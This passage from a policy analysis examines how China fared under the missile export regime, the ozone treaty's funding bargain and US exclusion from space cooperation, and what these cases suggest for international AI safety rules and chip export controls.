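Members nevertheless failed to agree on admitting China when they met in Seoul in October. The Arms Control Association's *Missile Regime Puts Off China* (2004) quotes an American official who said of China's export controls, "They're not there yet." In the weeks before the meeting, the United States had sanctioned eight Chinese companies, though it specifically accused only one of spreading missile technology. Members did not take up the application at their next annual meeting, in Madrid in 2005. American and British officials still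 doubted that China was carrying out its pledges, according to an article reposted by China Digital Times.

Supporters of admission argued that China would cooperate more if it helped write the rules. The Arms Control Association's *Does China Belong in the Missile Technology Control Regime?* added that membership would help prevent backsliding. Opponents feared that China would obstruct tighter controls, gain access to intelligence and escape some American sanctions. The Nuclear Suppliers Group had admitted China a few months earlier, and China's later reactor projects in Pakistan gave the opponents' case some support. But excluding China from the MTCR did not stop Chinese companies from selling missile components.

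Admission became harder for China when India joined the MTCR in 2016, because every existing member must agree to admit a new one. India can therefore block China's entry, just as China blocks India's entry to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

China is still not a member, but it has agreed to follow the guidelines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China* (2026). It has not completed the regime's formal process for non-members that follow the rules. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges* lists only Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia as having done so, and says China's application is still under review.

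### How well China complies

The Chinese government's own conduct has improved a great deal. American reports indicate that it no longer takes a direct part in transfers of complete missile systems, which it sold in the 1980s and early 1990s. *The Missile Technology Control Regime* (2011), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says that China "borrowed" the regime's guidelines for its own regulations. Officials were still treating those guidelines as a model seven years after the failed application.

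The United States has nevertheless repeatedly accused Chinese companies of helping foreign missile programmes. Between 2004 and 2014 it sanctioned the trader Li Fangwei, also known as Karl Lee, or his companies 14 times over missile sales to Iran. It offered up to $5 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction, but foreign reporters could still contact him in China. From June 2023 to May 2025, Washington announced at least eight more rounds of sanctions on people or companies in China for helping missile programmes in Iran, Pakistan or North Korea.

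In April 2026, the State Department called entities in China Iran's primary source for a range of goods used in its ballistic missiles. *US imposes sanctions on 13 tied to Iran weapons procurement* (Shalal, 2026) reports that some targets of new sanctions in September were in China and Hong Kong.

Sanctions are an imperfect measure of compliance. The September sanctions were part of an American campaign to isolate Iran during a war, and Washington can penalise a sale under its own laws even if the MTCR guidelines would allow it. Many of the goods are components with civilian uses, which are harder to control than complete missiles. Still, the same problem has lasted through several American administrations, and in 2023 the State Department reported that China had not resolved most of the cases raised the year before. Its 2024 and 2025 compliance reports do not discuss Chinese missile transfers,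 but another of its reports describes continued sales by Chinese firms in 2023 and 2024.

Beijing may be unable to police thousands of traders, or it may not want to. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, said in 2017 that after 20 years of too little effort, "over time it becomes a choice". The government's ability to control other activities at home supports his view. Some state-owned companies did respond to pressure. By 2006 companies under American sanctions, including NORINCO, were seeking American training in export controls, and they set up compliance programmes. But in 2011 NORINCO and two other Chinese companies tried to sell Libya $200 million of arms despite UN sanctions.

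### What the bargaining achieved

The table shows what each promise left out and whether it ended the American restriction.

| Chinese promise | What Washington was withholding | Did the restriction end? | Main gap in the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter, Feb 1992 | Satellites for launch, fast computers | Yes, in Mar 1992 | Never publicly named the M-11 |
| Joint statement, Oct 1994 | Satellites with missile-related parts | Yes, in Nov 1994 | Named only complete missiles |
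| Public statement, Nov 2000 | New satellite licences | Yes, until Sept 2001 | Left older contracts in dispute |
| Control list, Aug 2002 | Satellite licences | No | No presumption of denial |

Conditional denial worked fairly well at getting promises from China. China made the first three as part of a deal to lift restrictions, and its 2002 list carried out the third. Most of the promises also closed a gap in an earlier one.

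China also had reasons besides satellites to agree in 2000. It wanted to improve relations with Washington after Congress approved permanent normal trade with China, and to head off a bill that would have required more sanctions. Kan sees China's missile pledges as dependent on its relations with Washington, as Medeiros found its nuclear pledges were, so China might have agreed to less if it had been dealing with a country that had less to offer.

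Two episodes also directly test the claim that denial drives China away from shared norms. In 1993 China threatened to abandon its missile commitment because of sanctions, but it signed a stronger one the next year. In July 2000 a senior Chinese official reportedly warned that China would withhold non-proliferation cooperation if the United States deployed national missile defences. The United States left the treaty limiting those defences in June 2002, and China published its control list two months later.

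China did carry out one protest, suspending its part in talks on arms control in the Middle East after the 1992 fighter sale to Taiwan. Taiwan, which China regards as its own territory, was a more serious grievance than satellite licences. This suggests that a dispute over core security can damage cooperation even when a dispute over technology does not. Chinese leaders could come to see chips as a core security interest, which would make the missile record less reassuring.

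China kept its regulations in force without membership after the 2004 refusal, although it had no vote and had not regained satellite launches. But officials may enforce a law loosely even while it remains in force. If China had been admitted, its companies might have sold fewer components, or sold the same number and faced fewer sanctions. Nobody can tell from this record, because the regime has no inspectors and China was never a member.

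The missile case shows that the reward for following a norm can be something other than the technology the norm governs. Washington rewarded missile restraint with satellite launches, and it could in principle reward AI safety commitments with chips or something else China wants. China could also follow a foreign safety rule without joining the body that wrote it, as Chinese developers already do with their domestic version of the Seoul commitments.

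Compliance with AI safety rules would probably be harder to check than compliance with missile export rules. American officials took eight years to conclude formally that Pakistan had received complete M-11s, even with satellite photographs of what looked like missile crates. A company that skipped a safety test would leave no similar evidence to photograph. AI rules would also restrict China's own programme more than the missile rules did, since limits on a developer's best models would affect what China can build as well as what it can sell.

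## The ozone treaty: China and India joined once access was paid for

China and India refused to give up ozone-destroying chemicals unless richer countries helped them obtain the replacements. In June 1990 the members of the treaty that protects the ozone layer agreed to help, and both countries joined within two years. The treaty dealt directly with access to the technology they needed, whereas Washington rewarded China's missile promises with a benefit from a different field, satellite launches.

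### What the 1987 treaty required

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that would harm living things. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) destroy this ozone. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments adopted the Montreal Protocol.

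The original treaty, reproduced in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), required members to hold their use of CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, cut it by 20% from mid-1993 and halve it from mid-1998. They also had to freeze their use of fire-fighting chemicals called halons.

Developing countries could delay each step by ten years as long as they used less than 0.3 kg per person a year. China had about 1.1 billion people, so it could have used up to 330,000 tonnes a year, more than six times what its factories were making a decade later. The treaty would therefore have constrained China very little at first, but China would later have had to pay to replace an industry it was still building.

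The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. From January 1990, members had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members, and they promised to discourage exports of the technology for making those chemicals. The treaty exempted technology for making substitutes. Outsiders had trouble getting that technology mainly because a few Western chemical companies owned it.

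A country could also avoid the import ban without joining the treaty if it followed the rules in full and reported its data. Non-members therefore gained something by complying, whereas the nuclear suppliers promise outsiders nothing for following their guidelines.

### Why China and India stayed out

China and India could both join the negotiations, but they objected to the treaty's terms. The UN Environment Programme's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1987) records that the organisers invited every state, that China took part and that India sent observers.

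China and India thought that those who had caused the problem should pay to solve it. Developed countries had less than a quarter of the world's population in 1987 but consumed 88% of the CFCs produced (Pfluger 2010, *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*). China had twelve CFC factories by 1989 and India had four, and neither government wanted to bear the cost of converting them.

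India also worried about depending on foreign companies for chemicals it could not make itself. Two-thirds of its users were small or informal businesses, and officials did not know how to find them all, let alone regulate them. Indian critics called the treaty "green imperialism".

A Chinese environment official acknowledged that China, with a fifth of the world's people, would suffer most if the ozone layer broke down, but also said the call for modernisation was "so irresistible" that China would keep making the chemicals. China's fear of the damage was apparently real but not strong enough to make it join on the 1987 terms.

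At a London conference in 1989, China proposed an international fund and asked for free CFC substitutes. It was in a strong position because the treaty's members could not protect the ozone layer without China, India, Indonesia and Brazil. According to projections that Pfluger cites, growth in those four countries could have doubled CFC production from its 1986 level even if they had all followed the original rules.

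### The 1990 London bargain

In London in June 1990, the members decided to phase out CFCs completely by 2000, with a later deadline for developing countries. This made the treaty more demanding, but they also agreed to pay for much of the transition.

UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) sets out an interim Multilateral Fund of $160 million for 1991 to 1993, with up to $80 million more if other countries joined. The text did not name China or India, but later decisions show that the extra money was for them. UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1991) records that China's entry required an increase to $200 million. By December 1992, after India had joined, the fund stood at $240 million, according to the British parliamentary record, Hansard (1992). Each country's entry therefore added about $40 million. The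 United States, the largest donor, initially pledged $13.3 million a year.

Under UNEP's *Decision II/8*, the fund pays "agreed incremental costs", the extra expense of complying with the treaty, such as converting a factory, buying patents or retraining workers. Donors had to provide the money on top of their existing aid. Developing countries held seven of the fourteen seats on the committee that ran the fund. If the committee could not reach consensus, a decision needed a two-thirds majority overall and a majority of both the developing countries and the donors, so the donors could not impose their terms.

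The promise on technology was looser. Members had to take "every practicable step" to transfer the best available substitutes on fair and favourable conditions. Chris Patten, the British minister who chaired the meeting, told Parliament that governments could not guarantee the transfers "because they do not own the technology" (Hansard, 1990). Indian companies later had difficulty licensing a leading replacement for CFCs from its foreign makers.

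The London text partly protected developing countries if the promised money and technology did not arrive. It stated that their ability to comply would depend on receiving both. A government that could not meet its targets because it lacked either could notify the treaty's secretariat, and the other members could not start non-compliance proceedings against it while they considered the case. China had no such protection while it waited for American reactors.

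India's delegate said that the original treaty had discriminated against developing countries, and that the new text met many of their concerns. India had made the same complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but nobody rewrote that treaty to answer it. The Chinese and Indian delegations both said they would recommend joining. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that deplete the Ozone Layer* dates China's accession to 14 June 1991 and India's to 19 June 1992. When China joined, the fund had received only $12.7 million, so China was relying largely on promises of funding.

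In the joining model, where a state joins if B + V − C is greater than O, the main measures worked as follows.

| Measure | Agreed | Effect in the model | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year delay | 1987 | Lowered C | Developing countries could postpone the cuts |
| Payment of extra costs | 1990 | Lowered C | Donors paid for much of the conversion |
| Technology transfer | 1990 | Raised B | Members gained a claim to substitutes |
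| Half the seats on the fund's committee | 1990 | Raised B | Recipients had a say in how to spend the money |
| Trade restrictions | 1987, tightened in 1990 | Lowered O | Outsiders lost suppliers and customers |

None of these measures changed V, the safety gained by joining. New data showed that the ozone layer was thinning faster than scientists had predicted, which may have raised V.

### Money or trade restrictions

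Scholars disagree about whether the payments or the trade restrictions mattered more. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett emphasises the restrictions, which hurt non-members more as membership grew. By the London meeting, members accounted for over 90% of the production and use of the controlled chemicals. Barrett also thinks the payments were needed to make the treaty worthwhile for poorer countries. In a 1996 study of the fund, Elizabeth DeSombre and Joanne Kauffman give the fund more of the credit for bringing in developing countries, although they call it only a partial success.

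The evidence favours the fund over the import ban as the main reason China joined. The ban was in the 1987 text and took effect in January 1990, but China did not agree to join until the members offered money. Zhao and Ortolano, in *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, find that the fund played a key role in China's decision to ratify. They also cite China's wish to look responsible and its environment agency's interest in gaining new powers. The agency would manage the foreign money, so it had a reason to argue for the treaty.

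The effect of paying for access is hard to isolate because the London meeting also tightened the trade rules. From January 1993, every member had to stop exporting CFCs to non-members. Members were also drawing up a list of products containing CFCs that they would refuse to import from non-members. China exported refrigerators, so it risked losing markets if it stayed out of the treaty.

Trade probably mattered more to India. Pfluger considers payments the dominant reason for both countries but adds that India wanted to avoid sanctions. India joined two years after the fund was agreed and about six months before the export ban began, though it may have needed that time because it had so many small businesses to regulate.

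The dates when other countries joined suggest that the trade rules had some effect. Nine countries joined in 1991, 21 in 1992 and 31 in 1993, not counting new states that inherited their membership. Many were small countries that imported their CFCs and would lose their suppliers if they stayed out. But the fund was starting work in the same years and could pay them too.

Taiwan is a better test of trade restrictions alone. It could not join the treaty, because the UN does not recognise it as a state, and it received nothing from the fund. It cut its use of CFCs anyway, largely to protect its exports.

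Trade restrictions alone would have been less reliable against China and India. Both made their own CFCs, and together they had more than a third of the world's population, so they could have supplied a large market without trading with treaty members. The fund gave them a reason to join instead. The chip controls apply pressure much as the trade restrictions did, but without a comparable offer of help.

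### China's compliance and the CFC-11 episode

In 1999 the fund agreed to pay China $150 million to close factories making about 50,000 tonnes of CFCs a year, while India received $82 million for 23,000 tonnes, according to India Environment Portal's *To fix the hole*. China kept its main promise, shutting nearly all its remaining CFC production in July 2007, two and a half years before the deadline.

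The fund at first financed separate projects, so one factory could take money to convert while another kept using CFCs. It later paid China to phase out CFCs across whole sectors. *The Multilateral Fund and China's Compliance with the Montreal Protocol* finds that paying by sector was far more effective because it closed major loopholes.

The payments did not cover everything, at least early on. Development Alternatives' *The Montreal Protocol*, an Indian newsletter article from 1997, put the net cost of India's programme at about $1.6 billion, while the fund had approved some $24 million over four years. The $24 million was only the first payments towards the whole programme, but the gap shows why India had worried about having to pay the costs itself.

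China's most serious known violation came after 2010, the deadline for all countries to stop producing CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam. In 2018 scientists reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere was falling more slowly than it should, which meant that someone was releasing more of it.

In a 2019 paper in *Nature*, Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced much of the increase to eastern China, using air measurements from South Korea and Japan and models of how winds carry the gas. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with most of the increase coming from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Eastern China accounted for at least 40–60% of the global increase. The most likely source was new, illegal production. Production was probably larger than the measured emissions, because foam traps much of the gas and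 releases it slowly.

The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already reported in 2018 that Chinese foam makers were using CFC-11 because it was cheap. The Chinese government then inspected factories and prosecuted some offenders. Sunyoung Park and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2021 that annual emissions from eastern China had fallen by about 10,000 tonnes since 2014–2017, to about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, slightly below their level before the increase. They concluded that the world had probably avoided a substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery.

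As with missile components, Chinese companies broke a rule their government had accepted. But this problem shrank within about two years of its discovery, while the missile sales have continued for decades. Foreign scientists could measure the emissions without China's permission, which made the violation hard to deny. Beijing also had little reason to protect a few small chemical producers.

China later accepted further limits under the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). These chemicals replaced CFCs in many products and do not harm the ozone layer, but they strongly warm the climate. China accepted the amendment on 17 June 2021, according to the United Nations' *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2021). By then the United States had been restricting technology sales to the Chinese telecoms company Huawei for two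 years. China's first HFC limits took effect in 2024, more than a year after the chip controls began.

A dispute over technology therefore did not stop China from accepting a new environmental obligation. This is weaker evidence about AI, because HFCs are unrelated to chips and China had commercial reasons to lead the market for their replacements.

### Why the ozone bargain is hard to copy

DeSombre's *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (2000) calls that experience "remarkably particular" in its subtitle. One large donor in London said its support should not set a precedent for other negotiations, and the decision creating the fund states that it does not prejudge arrangements for other environmental issues.

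Substitutes made the treaty much easier to accept. Some chemicals were difficult to replace in certain uses, such as halons in aircraft, but China could mostly give up CFCs and still have refrigerators. A limit on the most capable AI models might mean giving up the capability. Norms on testing or incident notification would not require that, so a fund that paid for safety tests in poorer countries would be closer to the ozone model than paying countries to stop development.

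AI is also harder to measure from outside. Satellite images and power use can reveal a large data centre, but they would not show that a developer had skipped a safety test.

The most important difference from AI chips is that a better refrigerant gives a country no military advantage, so the donors could share substitutes without making themselves less secure. They worried mainly about the expense and their companies' patents. The United States could copy the London bargain by offering money or testing tools, but offering its best chips would defeat the stated military purpose of its export controls.

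## Space: a separate Chinese station and shared rules on debris

The United States has kept China out of most of its space projects since the late 1990s, largely because rockets and satellites have military uses. China now has its own space station and plans a base on the moon. The United States did not shut China out of the main safety bodies, and over the same period China took part in international rules on space debris, which endangers every country's satellites.

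### How the United States shut China out

China first lost foreign launch customers. In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying a satellite built by the American company Space Systems/Loral crashed seconds after take-off, and the company's engineers helped review the failure. A congressional committee later concluded that such advice had made Chinese rockets more reliable and could help Chinese missiles. In October 1998 Congress moved commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's export list to the State Department's munitions list, effective March 1999. The change also covered American parts in foreign satellites, so a European company might need US permission to launch from China.

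China was also absent from the International Space Station. The United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and eleven European countries signed the station's founding agreement in January 1998. In October 2007 a Chinese vice minister of science said China hoped to take part, but no invitation followed. Russia had received a conditional offer, and the United States brought it into the project in 1993 after it agreed to follow the missile export guidelines and stop transferring rocket-engine technology to India.

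The broadest restriction came in April 2011, in a clause that Republican congressman Frank Wolf added to the law funding NASA, the US space agency. Congress has kept the clause in later budgets. The Wolf Amendment forbids NASA and the White House science office from spending money to "participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally in any way with China" or with any Chinese-owned company. It also bars NASA from paying to host official Chinese visitors. NASA's *Grant Information Circular GIC 12-01A* applies the ban to universities and other grant holders, even when no money is exchanged. Caltech's *Wolf Amendment For NASA Funding and Work With JPL* exempts off-the-shelf purchases, because buying a finished product involves no collaboration.

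Since the 2012 budget, NASA has been able to work bilaterally with China if it certifies to congressional committees in advance that the activity carries no risk of passing sensitive technology or information to China. Later versions of the law also require NASA to consult the FBI and to avoid knowingly dealing with officials whom the United States has found directly involved in human rights abuses. Payload's *A Debate on the Wolf Amendment* describes this exception as prior approval from Congress, which is slightly stricter than what the law requires. The ban covers only bilateral work, so NASA can attend multilateral meetings with Chinese officials.

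NASA at first applied the clause more widely than Wolf intended. According to Physics Today's *Ban on US-China space program ties means missed opportunities for NASA*, NASA barred Chinese scientists from a 2013 conference at its Ames centre, then invited them again after Wolf explained that the clause did not cover Chinese individuals outside government. *Wolf Usurps NASA Authority on International Cooperation* (Kulacki, 2013) describes a 1997 agreement between the United States and China on measuring the Earth's shape and gravity. NASA suspended work under the agreement in 2011 and resumed it two years later.

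The Wolf Amendment sets no conditions that China could meet to end the ban, so it is an unconditional denial, like the chip controls. *China and NASA* (2016), a policy analysis, criticises the amendment for not being part of any wider effort to change Chinese conduct.

Supporters of the amendment defend it on security grounds. In a debate reported by Payload, Dean Cheng of the Potomac Institute argued that China's military is closely involved in its space programme, including at universities, and that Beijing is less open than Moscow was during the Cold War. Dan Hart of the Atlantic Council replied that export controls already protect sensitive technology, and that the amendment prevents small joint projects that could build trust. Congress seems unpersuaded by Hart's argument. A bill described in PolicyRisk's *Frank Wolf Space Security Act* would extend a similar ban to the National Space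 Council.

### Tiangong and the moon base

China launched the first module of its Tiangong station in April 2021 and added two more in 2022. Crews have lived there continuously since June 2022. The station is much smaller than the International Space Station, but China can build, supply and staff it without foreign help.

Foreign participation in Tiangong, China's space station, has developed slowly. In 2019 China and the UN's space office selected nine experiments for the station, involving institutions in 17 countries. European Space Agency astronauts had trained with Chinese crews, but in January 2023 the agency's director said it had neither the money nor the political approval to send anyone to Tiangong. Xinhua's *How is China exploring space together with the world?* (2026) reports that the first foreign astronaut, Muhammad Zeeshan Ali of Pakistan, reached the station on 25 November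 2026.

The larger rival project is the International Lunar Research Station, which China and Russia agreed to build in March 2021. China wants a basic version near the moon's south pole by 2035 and an extended one by 2045, and it hoped in 2024 to recruit 50 countries, according to SpaceNews. Russia is supposed to provide a small nuclear power plant. Moon Monday's *Achievements and shortfalls in global lunar exploration this half year* puts the plant's planned output at 5 kilowatts, with a launch in three parts during the 2030s.

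The latest counts of the lunar station's members differ by one. In October 2026 Russia's space agency counted 16 countries, including Russia and China, and two international organisations, according to the news agency RIA Novosti. A month later Xinhua reported that 17 countries and organisations had joined, which would match the Russian count if Xinhua left out China. Universe Magazine's *56th participant* (2025) names only 13 of the countries, among them Egypt, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, South Africa and Venezuela.

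The United States leads a much larger group, the signatories of the Artemis Accords, which are non-binding principles for civil space activity. Eight countries signed the Accords in October 2020, and Uzbekistan became the 77th signatory on 19 October 2026 (Shaw, 2026, *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*). The number of members is a poor measure of who is winning, because a government can sign the Accords without building anything, whereas the lunar station is a construction project.

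At least three countries belong to both groups: Senegal, Serbia and Thailand, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Serbia, Mauritius Bring Artemis Accords to 70* (2026). Serbia signed the Accords in Washington on 16 July 2026, the same day that other governments were in Shanghai to found WAICO. Serbia joined WAICO that month too. US officials have said that they are not asking countries to choose, according to Payload. Some signatories of the Accords also cooperate with China on science. China's Chang'e-6 and Chang'e-7 moon missions include instruments from France, Italy, Sweden and Switzerland, all of which have signed the Accords, as the American Institute of Physics points out.

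### How far exclusion caused the rival programme

China was planning a space station well before the Wolf Amendment. *China and NASA* traces the programme to a high-technology plan that Deng Xiaoping launched in the 1980s. In September 1992, the leadership approved a sequence of a crewed spacecraft, then a small laboratory and finally a permanent station. This approval came before the satellite law and the International Space Station agreement, and almost nineteen years before the Wolf Amendment. Beijing formally approved the final station design in 2010, also before the amendment.

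China's leaders wanted the prestige and engineering experience of human spaceflight, and they would probably have pursued both even with a place on the shared station. But an early plan for a separate station does not prove that exclusion made no difference, because governments can abandon plans or merge them. Russia was designing a successor to its Mir station when it joined the international project, and the successor's core module became part of the shared station. Sharing appealed to Russia because it was short of money in the 1990s. Because China was excluded, it never had to choose between its own station and the shared one, though it might have kept its own anyway.

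Exclusion is more likely to have shaped the lunar project. China and Russia founded it ten years after the Wolf Amendment, when NASA could not simply invite China into its own moon programme. China already had a series of robotic moon missions and needed partners for the next stage. Russia, however, was a full member of the International Space Station, and the head of its space agency had complained in 2020 that American plans for a station around the moon were too centred on the United States. A wish for more control would explain Russia's choice and at least part of China's.

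In the joining model, denying China space cooperation removed B, the benefits of membership, and a working Tiangong has since raised O, the value of China's outside option. Repealing the Wolf Amendment now would give NASA more freedom to cooperate, but China would have little reason to give up its station. China likewise kept the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank after the dispute over IMF votes ended.

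### Rules on debris

Objects in low orbit travel at more than seven kilometres a second, so a fragment the size of a marble can disable a satellite. A collision creates more fragments, which can cause further collisions. Debris from one country's satellite is as dangerous to other countries' satellites as to its own, so no government can make an orbit safe only for itself.

The basic law is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which China joined in December 1983. Under the treaty, governments are responsible for their companies' activities in space, must pay for certain damage and must consult others before doing something likely to cause harmful interference. In 1988 China joined three follow-up treaties, on rescuing astronauts, liability for damage and the registration of space objects.

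The main technical body is the Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee, which the American, European, Japanese and Russian space agencies set up in 1993. China's agency joined in 1995. Members share research and in 2002 agreed on guidelines for reducing debris. Under these guidelines, for example, operators should empty leftover fuel from old rocket stages so that the stages do not explode, and remove satellites from crowded low orbits within 25 years of the end of their missions.

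Two rounds of tighter exclusion had no visible effect on China's membership of the committee. China joined before Congress tightened the satellite rules, and stayed both after that and after the Wolf Amendment. It hosted the committee's annual meeting in Beijing in 2014. In 2019 it also joined the consensus in the UN's space committee on 21 guidelines for keeping space usable over the long term.

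China's worst violation also came in this period, on 11 January 2007, when it fired a missile at Fengyun-1C, one of its own weather satellites, about 860 kilometres up. The impact produced more than 3,000 trackable fragments, more than any other single event, and most were still in orbit fifteen years later. The committee's guidelines already said operators should avoid deliberately creating long-lived debris. Later in 2007 the UN's space committee, with China's agreement, adopted debris guidelines containing the same principle, and the General Assembly endorsed them.

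The test weakens any claim that membership made China behave well. But the test is also hard to blame on China's exclusion from civil projects, because its military purpose was to learn how to destroy satellites, and China would have wanted that ability even as a partner in the International Space Station. China has tested similar missiles since then without creating another cloud of long-lived debris. Foreign criticism and the growing number of Chinese satellites at risk may have contributed to this.

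### Warnings about collisions

The United States tracks objects in orbit more thoroughly than anyone else and has long warned other operators, including China, of possible collisions. Until recently, most warnings between the two space agencies came from NASA. *China reached out to NASA to avoid a potential satellite collision* reports that Alvin Drew, NASA's director for space sustainability, said NASA used to tell China to "hold still" while NASA moved its own satellite.

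On 1 October 2025 China's space agency warned NASA for the first time that a Chinese satellite and a NASA satellite might collide. It recommended that NASA keep its satellite on course and let China move the other. *China and U.S. take initial steps toward space-traffic coordination* (Werner, 2025) reports that Drew announced this at a conference in Sydney the next day. The Wolf Amendment and the chip controls were both in force at the time.

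This was a single message, and it was easy to send because it revealed little. Other countries could already track both satellites by radar. An AI incident notification, by contrast, would often reveal something a rival did not know.

In early 2021 NASA also obtained orbital data for China's Mars spacecraft from the Chinese space agency, to check for possible collisions with its own spacecraft. SpacePolicyOnline's *Culberson Will "Vigorously Enforce" Restrictions on NASA-China Relationship* records that NASA took part in a civil space dialogue between the two governments in Beijing in 2015. The exclusion therefore still allows safety contacts, but an engineer who needs a quick answer from a Chinese counterpart may have to consult lawyers first. The Space Review reports Drew's comment that the two countries have found it difficult to exchange data on possible collisions. In this case, US restrictions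 may obstruct safety work more than any Chinese resentment of the exclusion does.

China has practical reasons to want these contacts. In November 2025 three of its astronauts delayed their return from Tiangong after suspected debris cracked a window of their capsule, and they came home in another spacecraft. China is also launching networks of thousands of communications satellites, so it has much more to lose from a crowded orbit than it did in 1995.

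### Where the distinction is weaker

The case suggests that a state shut out of a joint programme may build a rival one and still take part in rules on a hazard it shares with the state that excluded it. However, the debris rules were easy to accept. They are voluntary and involve no inspections, and China had a seat on the committee seven years before the committee agreed its guidelines.

China's rocket launches show how little the rules can restrain a member. Between 2020 and 2022, it let four core stages of its Long March 5B, each weighing about 20 tonnes, fall back to Earth uncontrolled. Three had carried Tiangong's modules. Pieces of the first stage appear to have landed in villages in Ivory Coast, and Spain briefly closed part of its airspace during the last re-entry. Bill Nelson, then head of NASA, accused China of failing to share details of the rockets' paths. China replied that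 the risk of harm was extremely low. That was true of each flight, but a controlled descent into the ocean would have reduced the risk further.

Old and new Chinese rocket stages also create hazards in orbit. In April 2025 the International Space Station climbed about half a kilometre to avoid an object that seems to have come from a Chinese rocket launched twenty years earlier, according to NASA. In August 2024 a stage broke into more than 300 trackable pieces after delivering the first satellites of a new Chinese network. The Space Review reports that China has been leaving more stages in orbit as it builds satellite networks. Commercial haste and the desire to save fuel explain this better than exclusion does, since China has a direct interest in protecting the orbits it uses.

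The United States has also broken or waived debris rules, although nobody had excluded it. In a 2022 paper in *Nature Astronomy*, Michael Byers and colleagues reported that the US Air Force waived American debris standards for 37 of its 66 launches between 2011 and 2018. In March 2024, a piece of equipment discarded from the International Space Station went through the roof of a house in Florida. The United States also shot down one of its own satellites in February 2008, at an altitude of about 250 kilometres. Air resistance removed the fragments within two years, so the lasting damage was far smaller than from China's test.

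In December 2021 China complained to the UN that Tiangong had twice moved to avoid satellites from Starlink, the network run by the American company SpaceX. China said that the second satellite had been manoeuvring unpredictably. The astronomer Jonathan McDowell confirmed the close approaches from public orbital data, according to The Space Review. The United States replied that the risk had been too low to require an emergency warning and that it knew of no Chinese attempt to make contact. China based its complaint on the Outer Space Treaty, so it was using a shared rule to seek protection from the country that excluded it. Four years later, SpaceX said that a satellite from a Chinese launch had passed within 200 metres of one of its own without coordination.

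The Artemis Accords fit the Chinese argument better than the older debris rules do. Their principles include limiting debris and preventing missions from interfering with each other, and any government may sign, but China has not. Countries joining its lunar station instead accept a separate set of principles meant to be comparable, according to The Space Review, though SpacePolicyOnline notes that the details are not public. The Accords are attached to an American programme from which US law largely excludes China, so signing would bring Beijing few benefits and some embarrassment. But exclusion may not be the only reason China hasn't signed, because the Accords also endorse the use of lunar resources, which is disputed and has little to do with safety.

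China also refuses some debris rules that affect its weapons. In April 2022 the United States promised to stop missile tests that destroy satellites. That December the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to call on all countries to make the same promise, with China and Russia voting against. China objected that the proposal covered only one kind of test, left other space weapons alone and suited a country that had already finished its own tests. It had made a similar complaint about the 1963 nuclear test ban. China gave more weight to keeping its military options, even though debris from such a test would also threaten Tiangong.

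## Research on why states join, stay out or build rival bodies

Four older regimes are a small sample, and a different four might have led to a different conclusion. Political scientists have also studied membership across hundreds of international organisations, and some have built theories about when rising powers cooperate. None of this research is about chips, so its predictions for AI are partly inference.

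### Allies join together

In *Discriminatory Clubs*, Davis (2023) compares international organisations to social clubs that favor friends and exclude rivals, drawing on the membership rules of more than 300 organisations. Davis (2025) explains in *Who Joins the Club?* that founders often keep the rules vague on purpose so that members can admit an ally quickly and demand more concessions from a rival.

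Davis and Pratt (2020), in *The forces of attraction*, tested this idea on 231 organisations with economic functions between 1949 and 2014. They left out organisations that admit any state that applies. For every remaining pair of state and organisation, they recorded each year whether the state was a member and what share of the members were its allies, which gave them 570,695 observations.

Davis and Pratt found that states were more likely to belong to organisations where more of the members were their allies, even after accounting for trade. Raising the share of allies by 27 percentage points (one standard deviation) raised the probability of membership from 35% to 41%. Being allied with the member with the largest economy raised it by 12 percentage points. They also estimated that alliances explained 44% of the observations better than trade did. But their model included only those two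 explanations, so decisions made for other reasons were still counted under one of them.

Alliances mattered more than twice as much for membership in security organisations as in economic ones, and least in environmental ones. This fits two of the older cases. The missile regime turned China away after China had copied most of its rules, while the ozone treaty's members paid China to join.

The network of AI safety institutes looks much like one of Davis's clubs. Six of the eight states that belong to it besides the United States have defence treaties with Washington. So China would probably be outside the network even if Washington had never restricted its access to chips.

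Alliances don't form at random, so it is hard to tell whether they cause states to join the same organisations. Davis and Pratt therefore looked at 68 states that gained or lost at least ten alliances in a single year. Over the next five years, these states were more likely to join organisations with their new allies and less likely to join with their old ones. This is better evidence than a simple comparison between countries, but a state that changes sides often changes its economy and government too, which could also affect what it joins.

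Stone (2023), reviewing Davis's *Discriminatory Clubs*, also notes that for most organisations, researchers can see when a state joined but not whether it had applied before. A state opposed to the United States may never apply because it expects a refusal. Davis had application dates only for the World Trade Organization, where alliances predicted both which states applied and which were admitted.

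Stone also recounts that when the Universal Postal Union expelled apartheid South Africa, the country's leaders consoled themselves that mail still reached Taiwan, which was no longer a member either. The expulsion hurt South Africa's recognition more than its mail service. Similarly, China doesn't need to be a member of the institute network to use any testing methods the network publishes, but it has no access to the unpublished work and no say in future work.

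### When China holds out for better terms

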